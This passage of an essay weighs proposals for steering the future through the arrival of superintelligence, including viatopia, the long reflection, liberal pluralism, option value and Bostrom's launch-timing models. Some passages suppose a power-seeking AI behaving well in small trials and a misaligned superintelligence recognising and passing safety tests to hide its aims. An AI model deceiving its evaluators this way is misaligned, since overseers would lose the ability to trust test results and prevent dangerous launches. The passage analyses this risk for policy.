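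The essay also formally defines a viatopia as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome, meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. If that outcome is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0, a society with equal chances of each would qualify, and so would one that was certain to end up at 50. Most people would see an enormous difference between these two societies. Someone who thinks that any free, rich and peaceful future is nearly the best possible might say that some countries already qualify.

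MacAskill therefore suggests some features to look for, which he calls societal primary goods. The name comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who used "primary goods" for things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. MacAskill's provisional list for a society is:

- an abundance of material goods
- advanced science and technology
- enough coordination to prevent war and other destructive competition
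- the means to benefit from trade
- a very low risk of catastrophe

Avoiding war is probably the least controversial condition. Nearly everyone wants a low risk of catastrophe too, though someone who expects the future to contain more suffering than happiness may not want civilisation's survival guaranteed. Abundance is easier to dispute, since many monastic traditions treat wealth as an obstacle to a good life, and some environmentalists would prefer a smaller economy and more wilderness. Technology helps people achieve bad aims as well as good ones. People also object to some kinds of trade. Most societies forbid selling votes, and someone who thinks it absolutely wrong to create a certain kind of mind won't sell permission to do so at any price.

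Thomas Nagel raised a related objection to Rawls in 1973. He argued that wealth and liberty are much more useful to people with individual plans than to people whose way of life works only if the whole society shares it. A devout community, for example, might need a society of believers more than a wide choice of futures.

MacAskill's essay has a second list of conditions that help a society steer, including keeping many futures possible, encouraging people to reflect on their values, and arranging debates so that better arguments win. These are more controversial, because somebody who believes God has already revealed the right values has little reason to want open-ended reflection. People would also have to agree on who judges the arguments.

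A piecemeal reformer would pursue most of the primary goods anyway. Viatopia becomes more distinctive when MacAskill discusses power. In an 80,000 Hours interview with Rob Wiblin, he said the key questions include how widely people share power, whether AIs and future generations have any, and when society should make its major decisions. The list of primary goods doesn't answer these questions, and people with different moral views would answer them differently.

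### Would a long reflection ever end?

Robin Hanson thinks the long reflection is a dangerous mistake. He mainly argues that irreversible change is ordinary. Within a few decades, many small choices add up to changes that people could undo only with enormous effort. Nobody decided that English should be the main language of science, for example, but replacing it now would be very hard. To prevent such changes for centuries, a world government would have to control ordinary life, which is far more control than preventing nuclear war or pandemics would require.

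Hanson also expects that people would get used to a static world of debate and come to see it as ideal. *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* reprints his warning that the arrangement could then last forever, because a small group could veto any proposal to end it.

Ord's proposal is narrower than the one Hanson attacks. Ord would hold back only bold steps that might lock in much of the future, and he guesses that a bare minimum of binding international rules could provide existential security. But those steps include genetic improvements to human biology and the freedom to adopt new biological forms. Rules about those would affect clinics and families in every country, so Hanson is partly right about how much control this would require. The veto is easier to deal with, because if the reflection had an expiry date, people would need agreement to continue it rather than to stop it.

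One commenter replied to Hanson that even an endless reflection would be better than extinction, or than unrestrained competition that left little of what people now value. Hanson answered that he would prefer an unconstrained "Age of Em", his scenario of an economy run by brain emulations, to an eternal reflection. Their disagreement is partly about which futures are good, and a society would have to face it before agreeing to hold a reflection.

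Viatopia avoids most of this objection because it doesn't require a pause. It still risks becoming permanent, since MacAskill wants its structures to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them. Hanson's review on Overcoming Bias quotes MacAskill's name for this problem, the "lock-in paradox," in which people have to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values.

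### Would people stop learning?

A world that postponed its largest projects might stagnate, and its people might get worse at thinking. An engineer learns she was wrong when her bridge falls down. A society that mostly debates gets fewer such corrections, so ideas can spread because they flatter people or win them allies. If the economy also stopped growing, one group could get richer only at another's expense, and people would have a strong incentive to use moral arguments to claim a larger share.

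In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Felix Stocker doubts that philosophers do better work when they are sheltered from events. Thucydides hoped his history would be a possession for all time, but he could write it only because he had lived through a particular war. Philosophers in a long reflection would also have their own society to defend, as Aristotle did. If that society had been built by creating and destroying trillions of conscious AIs, they might be slow to see anything wrong with it.

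MacAskill's early description, in which people do little except debate, is open to this criticism. His later version calls for political experiments and more cultural diversity, so people could learn from how different societies fare. Growth could also continue during a reflection of a few centuries, as long as people were allowed to use the rest of the solar system, because energy use growing by 3% a year would take about 1,000 years to reach the total output of the Sun. It could not continue throughout a reflection of tens of thousands of years.

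This objection hardly applies to viatopia, because abundance and technological capability are on its list of goods.

### Who would stop the defectors?

A long reflection lasts only while everyone who could end it holds back. Stocker puts 10,000 years at about 500 generations, and each of them would have to give up things it wanted for very distant descendants. Anyone who expected somebody else to break the agreement would also have a reason to break it first.

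Suppose ten states or companies could send self-copying spacecraft to other stars, and each had a 0.1% chance of doing so in any year. The chance that none would is about 37% over a century and practically zero over 1,000 years. A single launch might be enough to defeat an agreement to hold back, since nobody may be able to catch the spacecraft. Stocker concludes that only authoritarian institutions could maintain such an agreement. Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism* gives the establishment of a world government as an example of the lock-in that MacAskill wants to avoid.

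Stocker thinks the best reply is that the reflection could be short. All the thinking humans have ever done amounts to roughly 10³⁶ operations, and a planet-sized computer could perform 10⁴² each second. If computation can answer moral questions, people might have the answers within days, before anyone had much reason to defect. But they would have to build the computer first, and they could make irreversible mistakes along the way.

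People would also have to believe the AI's answers. In 2018 MacAskill said it would be reckless to tell AIs to work out what is right and then do it. He wanted AIs to supply the arguments and people to make the judgements. Faster computers don't help people read or argue faster, so leaving the judgements to people limits how short the reflection can be.

Abundance might weaken the motive to defect among people who want long and comfortable lives, since once they have plenty they gain little by fighting for more. But someone who wants to fill as much of the universe as possible with followers of a religion would still gain by fighting, and one such defector could be enough.

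MacAskill would also divide the power to enforce the rules. He thinks any one democracy has a reasonable chance of becoming authoritarian during the transition to superintelligence, but five are unlikely to all do so. If each had a 20% chance and the risks were independent, the chance that all five would do so would be about 0.03%. The real figure would be higher, because the same AI tools would tempt leaders in every country. He was discussing a joint project to build superintelligence, and he admitted to Wiblin that there is "a huge tension" between such a project and his wish to spread power widely.

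Almost all of this objection applies to viatopia. It needs to stop anyone from seizing control and ending the process, though it may not need to stop people from settling space.

### Can safety really come first?

Stocker's central argument is that people can't make themselves safe first and leave the big decisions until later, because becoming safe requires big decisions. Eliminating the risk of nuclear war might take a world government, or one state with a monopoly on nuclear weapons. If people enhanced their own intelligence to reflect better, they would already have answered one of the main questions they were supposed to reflect on. A further criticism, noted on the EA Forum, is that reducing catastrophic risk and keeping moral options open conflict at every stage, so it may not make sense to do one before the other.

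Stocker is probably right that the stages can't be separated cleanly, but choosing the safety measure that is easier to undo would still make sense. For example, an inspection treaty that lapses after 20 years and a permanent world government might both reduce the risk of nuclear war, but only the treaty leaves the question of world government open. Existential security doesn't require zero risk, so people could also refuse permanent control that would make them only slightly safer.

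Setting up a viatopia involves irreversible decisions too. MacAskill compares it to the US Constitutional Convention of 1787, where the delegates fixed a process for making decisions and left most outcomes open. But the delegates also forbade any amendment before 1808 that would let Congress ban the import of slaves, and guaranteed every state an equal vote in the Senate unless it agreed to give that up. Some states had threatened to stay out of the union without these terms. Whoever negotiates the rules of a viatopia may face similar demands.

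A reflection could also finish too late to matter. A commenter on Hanson's critique pointed out that it might take several centuries, while people will probably have settled what to do about AGI within a century or two. Viatopia is more useful here because MacAskill means it to guide decisions during the transition.

### Different ideals and the right to leave

Even safe and patient reflection might not find a single answer, if Berlin was right that genuine values conflict. Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) offers a way to live without one. Nozick thought people differ too much for one society to be best for everyone. Even if there were one ideal pattern, he thought it "enormously unlikely" that anyone could design it (quoted in the Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick*, 2023).

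His utopia is a framework in which groups can start communities based on their own ideals, people may leave, and no group may impose its ideal on another. *How to understand the concept of liberal utopia* (Bader, 2026) presents this as a positive vision because everyone can experiment with their own idea of a good life.

MacAskill's related idea, a "morally exploratory world", relies on people's free choices for the best societies to win out over time. Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023) points out that preserving many values to avoid early lock-in is different from accepting deep moral disagreement. MacAskill wants variety partly because it helps people find better values. A more thorough pluralist would want the variety to continue even if one group became convinced it had found the best values.

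*The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?* (Ramsahoye, 2026) describes how such a world could fail. If people and ideas cross borders too easily, one culture might replace all the others. If 1% of the members of every small community moved to the most popular community each year and nobody moved back, 63% of the small communities' members would be gone after a century. If borders are closed, a cruel community can keep its members forever. A community could also use AI to design members who never want to use their right to leave.

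The right to leave does little for people who have nowhere to go, or for children who have never heard of anywhere else. To make the right usable, somebody might have to require communities to admit refugees, teach children about other ways of life, and not design minds that cannot leave. Some communities would reject these rules on moral grounds, so a power above all the communities would have to enforce them. Liberal pluralism therefore needs an enforcer too, though a less intrusive one than a long reflection would need, because most people could pursue their aims immediately.

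### Letting markets find the way

In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) would rely on the existing system, in which democracies govern markets and correct their failures. They call viatopia and the long reflection "faint-heartedly liberal", since both sound liberal in the abstract but could become illiberal in practice. In their view, choosing good institutions may matter more than imagining good outcomes. They point out that Marx identified real problems in early industrial societies, including concentrated wealth and pressure on wages, but was wrong to expect a crisis that required a post-capitalist society. Democracies built welfare states, and wages rose far above the levels of his time.

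Part of their case is that workers and consumers know many things they can't easily put into words, and reveal some of this knowledge when they choose between products at different prices. An AI planner could process far more data than a human one, but it might still lack information that appears only when people make such choices.

Goldstein and Salib are also less worried than MacAskill about who claims space first. Owners can sell to people who would make better use of a resource, and inventors can find substitutes if the owners refuse to sell. Rockefeller and Carnegie gained huge early leads in oil and steel, but neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. Goldstein and Salib think that clear, medium-sized property claims, even first-come ones, work better than common ownership or equal shares. Common ownership weakens the incentive to use resources well, and dividing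 them into tiny shares makes it expensive to assemble enough to use.

Under this proposal, nobody has to stop what they're doing or agree about ultimate values, which is a great advantage. But the historical examples support it less than they seem to. The US government could break up Standard Oil because it was stronger than the company, but a company with superintelligence might be stronger than any government. Trade redistributes resources only if the owners want to sell, and an owner with a plan for a whole galaxy may refuse forever. Inventors have found substitutes for many materials, but matter and energy in general have no obvious substitute. The welfare state took many decades to develop, and the transition to superintelligence may be shorter than that.

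Goldstein and Salib accept that liberal institutions need updating, perhaps radically, to include AIs. Which AIs may vote or own property is a moral question that markets can't settle, because prices reflect only the wishes of those allowed to buy and sell. If people treated conscious AIs as property, prices would reflect what owners would pay for them but not what the AIs wanted.

### When two options exclude each other

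"Keep options open" is clear advice when people can switch from one choice to the other but not back. If they leave distant galaxies alone, they can still settle most of them later, but if they send settlers, they may never be able to recall them. Keeping options open then means waiting, as long as people don't lose too much by the delay.

Sometimes both choices rule out future options. Suppose AI discovers a treatment that stops ageing. Releasing it might let a dictator rule indefinitely, but withholding it would mean that millions of people who could have lived die each year. Counting the options on each side doesn't help, because anyone can change the count by dividing one option into several. People have to decide how much the lives matter compared with the risk of permanent tyranny, and the principle of keeping options open doesn't settle that. It still gives them a reason to look for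 a better choice, such as setting strict term limits on political office before releasing the treatment.

A long reflection would face a choice like this before it began, because someone would have to decide who takes part. If there were ten billion humans and a trillion AIs, giving each one vote would let the AIs outvote the humans a hundred to one. If the AIs were excluded, humans would be judging the interests of beings whose work they profit from. Delaying the creation of so many AIs would keep both possibilities open for a while. Once the AIs exist, any rule about who votes will favour some final aims over others.

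## When is waiting worth what it costs?

Waiting keeps options open, but in the meantime people die of diseases that AI might have cured, and a rival may make the decision for everyone. Economists have a way to compare these drawbacks with the value of learning more before making an irreversible choice.

### What a delay can buy

In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, analysed decisions such as whether to log an ancient forest. A government that spares the forest this year can still log it next year, but it can't get the forest back after logging it. The economists found that the usual comparison of expected costs and benefits favours logging too often, because it treats today's estimates as final and leaves out what the government could learn while the forest still stands.

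Suppose a legislature is considering a permanent rule that lets AIs own property. The rule is worth 100 points if it turns out well and −100 if it turns out badly, and legislators think it has a 60% chance of turning out well. The expected value of adopting it now is 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20 points. Having no rule is worth 0, so the usual comparison favours adoption.

The legislature could also wait a year and lose 10 from the delay. If it then knows for certain how the rule would turn out, it will adopt a good rule and reject a bad one. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 − 10 = 50, which is 30 more than acting now. That 30 is the expected loss of 40 that waiting prevents (a 40% chance of losing 100) minus the 10 lost from the delay. Waiting for certain knowledge is better than acting now whenever the expected loss it prevents is larger than the loss from the delay.

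Research seldom gives certainty. Suppose a year of it gives the right answer only 70% of the time. There is a 42% chance that the rule is good and the result is favourable, and a 12% chance that the rule is bad but the result is still favourable. If the legislature adopts the rule only after a favourable result, waiting is worth 42 − 12 − 10 = 20, the same as acting now. Research that was right 60% of the time or less would have no value, because the legislature would do at least as well by ignoring it and adopting the rule.

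Somebody else may also act first. Suppose the research is perfect, but another country might settle the matter in the meantime and leave nothing to gain. If the chance of that is 50%, waiting is worth half of 60, minus 10, which is again 20. If the other country's decision would do harm, worth −50, waiting is no better than acting now once the chance reaches only 27%.

Waiting has value only if the action is hard to reverse, people learn something during the delay, the choice stays open, and those who eventually make it use what has been learned.

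If the rule were reversible, the legislature could adopt it at once, watch what happened, and repeal it if the results were bad. This would be better than waiting a year for perfect knowledge, as long as the total loss from the damage and the repeal was less than 25. A legislature that can make a rule easy to repeal may therefore have no reason to delay it.

### When the wrong people inherit the choice

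*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, a post on the EA Forum, challenges the assumption that later deciders will choose well. It concerns a more extreme choice than the property rule. Some people who doubt that humanity's future will be good still want to prevent extinction, because our descendants will know more and could end civilisation if that turned out to be best. The post replies that the worst futures are the least likely to contain people with both the power and the motives to do this, because a world with such people would probably not be so bad.

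The post quotes Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz, who make the same argument about settling space. They expect most of the harm to come from futures under indifferent or malicious control, where those in charge would make worse decisions than people could make today. It also quotes Lukas Gloor's point that careful, altruistic people who were willing to change course would already have avoided most bad futures. Leaving a decision to such people is safe, but futures under their control were not a major worry to begin with.

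The property rule shows how much this can matter. Suppose there is a 40% chance that next year's legislators will ignore the research and adopt the rule. If that chance doesn't depend on whether the rule is good, waiting is still worth 34, well above the 20 from acting now. But suppose the rule does harm only when selfish people come to power and use AIs to hide their wealth. Those people would then be making the decision whenever the rule does harm, and they would adopt it. Waiting would be worth only 60 − 40 − 10 = 10, because the legislature would adopt the same rule in every case, a year later.

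In both versions, 60% of future legislatures are responsible, but waiting is worth more than three times as much in the first. The value of waiting therefore depends on who will hold power when the choice matters most, as well as on how good future decision-makers will be on average. In the second version, keeping selfish people out of office would guarantee that the rule turned out well. Adopting it at once would then be worth 100 instead of 20, a far larger gain than any choice about timing could bring.

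Decent people can misuse a delay too. One commenter on the post says that many people hold values he finds horrifying, such as a strong wish for retribution, so long reflection might end in a decision he would hate. He adds that it would be no comfort if machines bent on turning the universe into paperclips first reflected on what colour to make them.

Another commenter says the title overstates the argument, which is about extinction and not option value in general. That seems right. The objection to option value is strong when the danger is that someone will seize power, because a successful takeover also determines who makes every later choice. It is much weaker when well-meaning people don't know something, such as whether a certain kind of AI can suffer. Gloor still gives option value some weight, partly because our descendants will know more about the world.

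### Lessons that come only from use

People may also learn very little by waiting if the only way to learn how a technology behaves is to use it. In 1998, the United States licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against a virus that causes severe diarrhoea in infants, after trials in which about 10,000 babies received it. Within a year, doctors found that it caused a dangerous bowel blockage in roughly one baby in 10,000, and the manufacturer withdrew it. A side effect that rare has about a 37% chance of never appearing in a trial of that size. If it appears once or twice, researchers can't easily tell whether the vaccine caused it.

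AI systems can have rare faults of the same kind. They also have effects that can't be observed in a laboratory, such as how a school changes when all its pupils use the same AI tutor. Sam Altman made this argument in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), writing that releasing systems gradually gives people and institutions time to understand them and adapt. OpenAI earns money from those releases, but the argument doesn't depend on that.

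Trying something on a small scale can combine the advantages of acting and waiting. Suppose one of ten equal regions adopts the property rule permanently, and after a year everybody can see whether it works. The expected value in that region is 2. The other nine regions wait and then choose correctly, which is worth 45 after subtracting their share of the loss from waiting. The total is 47, compared with 20 for a year of research that is right 70% of the time. The trial is almost as good as waiting a year for perfect knowledge, which was worth 50, because only one region in ten has to adopt the rule before knowing whether it works.

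This works only if the harm stays inside the region and shows up within the year. A computer virus written by an AI would do neither. An AI that wanted power might also behave well in every small trial, because it would gain nothing by revealing its aims before it could succeed. The manufacturer could withdraw RotaShield because a vaccine can't resist withdrawal, and because no business or ministry depended on it. Learning from use is therefore a good reason to release weak and replaceable systems early, but not systems that people might be unable to shut down.

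### Surgery for a fatal condition

Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) is the best-known attempt to calculate how long to wait. Bostrom, a philosopher who did much to draw attention to the risk of human extinction from AI, asks when launching superintelligence would be best for people already alive. He uses "AGI" and "superintelligence" loosely because his argument doesn't depend on the difference, and he treats the launch as a single event to simplify the mathematics.

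Bostrom's main point is that people are in danger without superintelligence too. About 170,000 people die every day, and most people now alive will die within a few decades. He says that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", in answer to the slogan that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. He compares building it to dangerous surgery for a patient with a fatal heart condition, who may die on the operating table but will certainly die without the operation. Others have compared it to Russian roulette, in which a healthy person risks death for nothing.

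The simplest model has two options, launching now and never launching. Bostrom estimates that the average person would live 40 more years without superintelligence, roughly world life expectancy minus the median age. He supposes that with superintelligence, medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. In rich countries, about 0.07% of healthy people that age die each year. Someone who faced that risk every year would live about 1,400 years (1/0.0007) on average.

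If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever x is below about 97%.

That threshold depends mostly on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence extended the average remaining life only from 40 years to 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. If a safe launch instead gave a 10% chance of lives of 1,400 years and a 90% chance of no change, average life expectancy would be 176 years and the threshold would be 77%. The same threshold applies if the treatments work but only one person in ten receives them. These are still very high risks, so Bostrom's basic point holds even if the medical benefits are quite uncertain. But the model measures only life expectancy, and few people make choices on that basis alone. Bostrom remarks that hardly anyone would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining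 life and dying at once.

### Waiting for a safer launch

Besides launching now or never, people can launch later, when safety research may have made it less dangerous. In Bostrom's next model, each year of waiting cuts the risk of catastrophe by a fixed proportion, but some people die before the launch.

Let r be the rate at which safety work reduces the risk, m₀ the yearly chance of dying before the launch, and m₁ the yearly chance of dying after a successful one. It is best to launch when the risk has fallen to

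(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

Suppose safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, which makes r about 0.105. With m₀ at 1/40 and m₁ at 1/1,400, the formula implies that waiting stops being worthwhile once the risk falls to about 19%. At that level, another year of work would remove about two percentage points of risk, but about 2% of people would die during that year who would otherwise have lived to benefit from the launch.

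The table applies the formula to different speeds of safety progress.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 31 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

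All but one of these waits match the table in the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The table lists 14.3 years where the formula gives 31, which looks like a copying error.

Very fast and very slow safety progress can both favour an early launch. Fast progress means the safety work is soon finished, while very slow progress means that waiting achieves little and people keep dying in the meantime. The longest waits are justified when the risk starts high and progress is slow but still reduces it meaningfully.

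Bostrom then changes the assumptions. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, the best wait is 9.4 years. It rises to 11.3 years if people discount the future by 3% a year, because distant centuries then count for less. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, the best wait drops to 6.7 years. If people also have a moderate dislike of gambling with their lives, it rises to 8.4 years, and the risk at launch is still about 21%.

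All these waits are too short because the model assumes a constant 1 in 40 risk of dying each year. At that rate, 2.5% of people, or about 200 million, would die each year. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.75%. The model matches real lifespans on average, but real deaths come mostly in old age, so far fewer people would die during a short delay than it assumes. With the real death rate, the risk at which to launch in the 10% case drops from 19% to about 6%. The wait from a starting risk of 50% then grows from nine years to between 15 and 20, depending on how fast the death rate rises as today's population ages.

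People of different ages would also choose differently. If each person's yearly risk of death is constant and safety work cuts the danger from AI by 10% a year, someone with ten years left should want to launch when that danger falls to 48%, while someone with 60 years left should wait until it falls to 13%. Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick and the poor generally have reason to want an earlier launch than the young and comfortable, and that a society which gives extra weight to its worst-off members should therefore move faster. The conclusion about society holds only if the worst-off would receive the benefits, which he assumes in his calculations.

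Better medicine would weaken the case for hurrying. If ordinary research or specialised AI raised the average remaining life from 40 years to 100, the launch point in the 10% case would drop from 19% to about 8%. Bostrom agrees that such a breakthrough could justify a much longer delay, but he doesn't estimate how likely it is. That is an important gap because the case for speed depends so heavily on the number of people dying.

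### A short pause once AGI exists

Safety research may not progress at a steady rate. Before AGI exists, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once they have the real system, they can probe it under controlled conditions and use its abilities to help them. Bostrom expects this to produce a "safety windfall", a burst of rapid progress that slows once researchers have solved the easier problems.

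In one model, the risk falls by 70% a year for about four months after AGI becomes available, then by 25% a year for another year. After that it falls by 5% or 10% a year for five years, and by 2% a year from then on. The risk falls by nearly half in the first 16 months, but at 5% a year, the remaining risk falls by less than a quarter over the next five years.

The best plan is therefore usually to pause while the windfall lasts. Suppose AGI is ten years away and safety work reduces the risk by 5% a year until then. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives a best pause of about four months if launching today would carry a 20% risk, and about 16 months if the risk would be between 50% and 99%. If AGI is five years away, the best pause for a 95% risk grows to five years, because less safety work is done before AGI arrives.

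The best plan changes if people can also speed up the arrival of AGI. Suppose AGI would normally take five years, launching it today would carry a 50% risk of killing everyone, and safety work reduces that risk by 5% a year. In the model, the best plan is to reach AGI immediately, pause for 16 months, and launch 3.7 years before AGI would otherwise have arrived, with a risk of about 26%. Taking the full five years to reach AGI and then pausing for 16 months would lower the risk to about 20% but delay the launch by five years.

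Bostrom summarises his strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach AGI quickly and then pause before launching it. The case for the pause is more convincing than the case for speed. Researchers would probably learn a great deal from having the real system, so a pause at that point should improve safety more than an equally long pause earlier. But the case for reaching AGI quickly depends on the size of that benefit, which Bostrom assumed rather than measured. Racing also makes a later pause harder to arrange. His calculations assume that one person could set the launch date, though he admits that nobody can, and he lists many ways in which a badly run pause could backfire.

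### Letting the test results decide

A fixed date makes little sense if people can learn more about the system while they wait. In Bostrom's most elaborate model, the new system's chance of causing catastrophe is unknown, and is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Researchers test the system each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth. The system's chance of failing a test equals its chance of causing catastrophe, so a system with a 20% risk fails 20% of the time.

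The average risk starts at 50%. By Bayes' rule, a formula for updating beliefs on new evidence, it falls to about 20% if the system passes one test and rises to about 80% if it fails. A second pass lowers it to 12%. These figures leave out the safety work between tests, which lowers the risk further. The tests are good at exposing terrible systems, but they can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

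The best policy is then to launch soon if the system keeps passing its tests and to keep working on it if it fails, rather than to fix a launch date in advance. In most of Bostrom's scenarios, a system that starts out fairly safe launches within a year or two, and a dangerous one takes longer. This is the same problem the legislature faces, except that the decision-maker here can keep waiting and learning for as long as that is worthwhile.

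The policy depends on the tests being reliable. The Swedish mathematician Haggstrom warns in *Full speed ahead!* that a misaligned superintelligence might understand its situation well enough to hide its aims, and says there is growing evidence of such awareness in present systems. Suppose the three most dangerous kinds of system in Bostrom's model could recognise a test and always passed it. After a pass, the average risk would be 51%, slightly higher than before the test. People who took the pass as good news would launch some of the most dangerous systems early.

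Bostrom says that testing has value only if decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results. A company that has promised investors a spring launch may justify repeating a failed test until the system passes. If a system has an 80% chance of failing each independent test, it has about a 67% chance of passing at least one of five.

### When future people count

Bostrom's calculations cover only people alive today. If future generations count as well, the harm from waiting has to be measured differently. One person's death is a tragedy, but it doesn't prevent later generations from living. Only a catastrophe that ends or permanently ruins civilisation does that, so the relevant risk of waiting a year is the chance that something other than advanced AI causes such a catastrophe during that year.

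That chance is probably far below 2.5%. In Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), waiting exposes humanity to these other dangers for longer, while launching carries a single risk that shrinks as safety improves. In the model, the best time to launch is when another year of waiting would raise the chance of a safe launch by the same proportion as it would lower humanity's chance of surviving until launch.

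If the other dangers amount to 0.1% a year and safety work again cuts an initial 50% risk by 10% a year, it is best to wait about 38 years and launch when the risk is just under 1%. For people alive today, Bostrom's formula gave a wait of about nine years and a risk of 19% at launch.

| Whose interests count | Yearly cost of waiting | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive today, in Bostrom's model | 2.5% die | 9.4 years | 19% |
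| All future people, if other dangers are low | 0.1% chance of losing the future | 38 years | 0.9% |
| All future people, if other dangers are high | 1% chance of losing the future | 17 years | 9% |

The last row shows that caring about the distant future doesn't always mean favouring a long delay. If engineered viruses or nuclear war were likely to destroy civilisation soon, and superintelligence could prevent that, waiting would be dangerous for future people too. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also noticed that selfish actors who mainly want to survive should accept larger risks than humanity as a whole should. Giving them better safety techniques may therefore not always make the world safer, because it might just persuade them to launch sooner.

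Bostrom reached a more cautious conclusion in a 2003 paper. He now summarises it as showing that even very long delays can in theory be best for the world if they reduce the risk of losing the future. For example, if civilisation could flourish for a billion years, making its survival one percentage point more likely would add ten million years of flourishing on average, while a century's delay would lose only a hundred.

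The economist Charles Jones built a different model in 2024. As Bostrom describes it, a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but might cause extinction in any year. The best choice depends heavily on how quickly the benefit of extra wealth shrinks as people get richer. People who are already comfortable may gain little from becoming ten times richer, so they shouldn't risk much for it. Here too, the case for taking large risks comes mostly from medicine, because the planner can accept far more risk if the AI also makes people live longer.

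*The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions*, a post on the EA Forum, raises an objection to long delays. A giant asteroid would kill everyone and leave no civilisation behind, but after an AI takeover the AIs would remain and might build a civilisation of their own. A utilitarian, who wants as much wellbeing as possible whichever species enjoys it, therefore can't assume that a takeover would be a total loss. If a future run by AIs were half as good as a human one, the level of risk at which it is best to launch in the 38-year example would double to about 1.9%. But nobody knows whether such AIs would be conscious, let alone happy, and if they weren't conscious, a utilitarian would consider the takeover as bad as the asteroid.

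Some people will reject both ways of counting. They may care about humanity's survival without thinking that every possible future person matters as much as someone alive today. Even a little concern for the future makes a long wait more attractive. In the 10% case, under Bostrom's assumptions, waiting another ten years after the best date would shorten the life expectancy of people alive today by about 10%, but it would reduce the risk of extinction from 19% to about 6.5%.

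### Who agreed to the operation?

A surgeon who believes an operation would help still needs the patient's consent. Haggstrom objects that Bostrom doesn't mention consent, although developing advanced AI would be like operating on everyone at once. He accepts that requiring every person on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he proposes requiring the consent of a solid majority of the world's population instead.

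Haggstrom also doubts that people want what the model assumes. He expects that most would refuse even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for a life of 1,000 years, and would think it absurd to be asked. Many also care about their descendants or about humanity's survival, and Bostrom leaves most of that out. He does consider concern for living relatives, but argues that it roughly cancels out because the young care about their grandparents as much as the old care about their grandchildren.

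Bostrom could reply that delay also happens without consent, since nobody has asked people dying of cancer whether they would prefer an earlier launch. That is a fair point, but most people think exposing someone to a new danger is worse than failing to rescue them from an old one, which is why doctors may not operate on an unwilling patient even to save her life. Someone who rejects that distinction will find Bostrom's calculation much more persuasive. Majority consent wouldn't fully satisfy people who accept the distinction, because those who voted no would face the same risk as everyone else.

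Another objection to the 97% figure comes from a footnote, where Bostrom says that the chance of doom could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. The simple model therefore treats two very different cases the same. In the first, everyone faces a 97% chance of dying together and a 3% chance of living for 1,400 years. In the second, 97% of people certainly die, and the remaining 3%, about 250 million people, live for 1,400 years. Average life expectancy is 42 years in both, slightly more than the 40 years people have now, so both count as improvements.

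Almost everyone would find the second case monstrous, since it kills billions of people so that a few can live for a very long time. But the survivors could rebuild, have children and preserve what humanity has made, whereas the first case has a 97% chance of leaving nobody alive. Anyone who cares even slightly about humanity's survival therefore has a reason to think the first case is worse.

The two cases differ in fairness, as a defender of the model can point out. In the first, everyone faces the same risk and nobody is sacrificed for anyone else, while the second produces extreme inequality. But few people would accept the second case even if a fair lottery chose the 3% and so gave everyone the same chance. It seems more likely that average life expectancy is the wrong thing to maximise when the stakes are this high.

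Bostrom's later models account for people valuing extra years less as their lives get longer. With the moderate adjustment he takes from health economics and no discounting of the future, the 97% threshold falls only to about 93%. It would fall much further if years beyond a normal lifespan added little value, which Bostrom calls the "full cup" view and rejects. He argues that old people may seem to have had enough of life because they are ill and lonely, and that superintelligence might change that. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study suggests that people still value life at 80, but it doesn't show how much they would risk for another thousand years.

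Bostrom writes that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, and that he has left the interests of future generations for later work. Haggstrom thinks such disclaimers won't stop powerful people from using Bostrom's paper as a reason to hurry, and he named Dario Amodei as someone it might encourage. Amodei later called for slower development, in September 2026, so Haggstrom's fear about him has not come true so far.

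## What does slow institutional deliberation add, and can it finish in time?

Haggstrom's worldwide vote would mean little if most voters had never heard the arguments for and against a launch. Ordinary polls have the same weakness. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects five national polls in which between 55% and 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. People might answer differently after spending a few days studying the evidence and discussing it with others who disagree.

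Defenders of public deliberation want to know that second answer before a government makes a major commitment. Legislatures and courts deliberate too, but for AI the usual proposal is a citizens' assembly. Its organisers pick members by lottery so that the group resembles the population, forming what *Reimagining Democracy for AI* calls a "representative microcosm". The members hear evidence, argue and make recommendations.

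Supporters expect deliberation to expose errors, because people who disagree look for faults in each other's reasoning. They also expect it to include the people a decision would harm, and to make people more willing to comply with the decision.

### Finding errors

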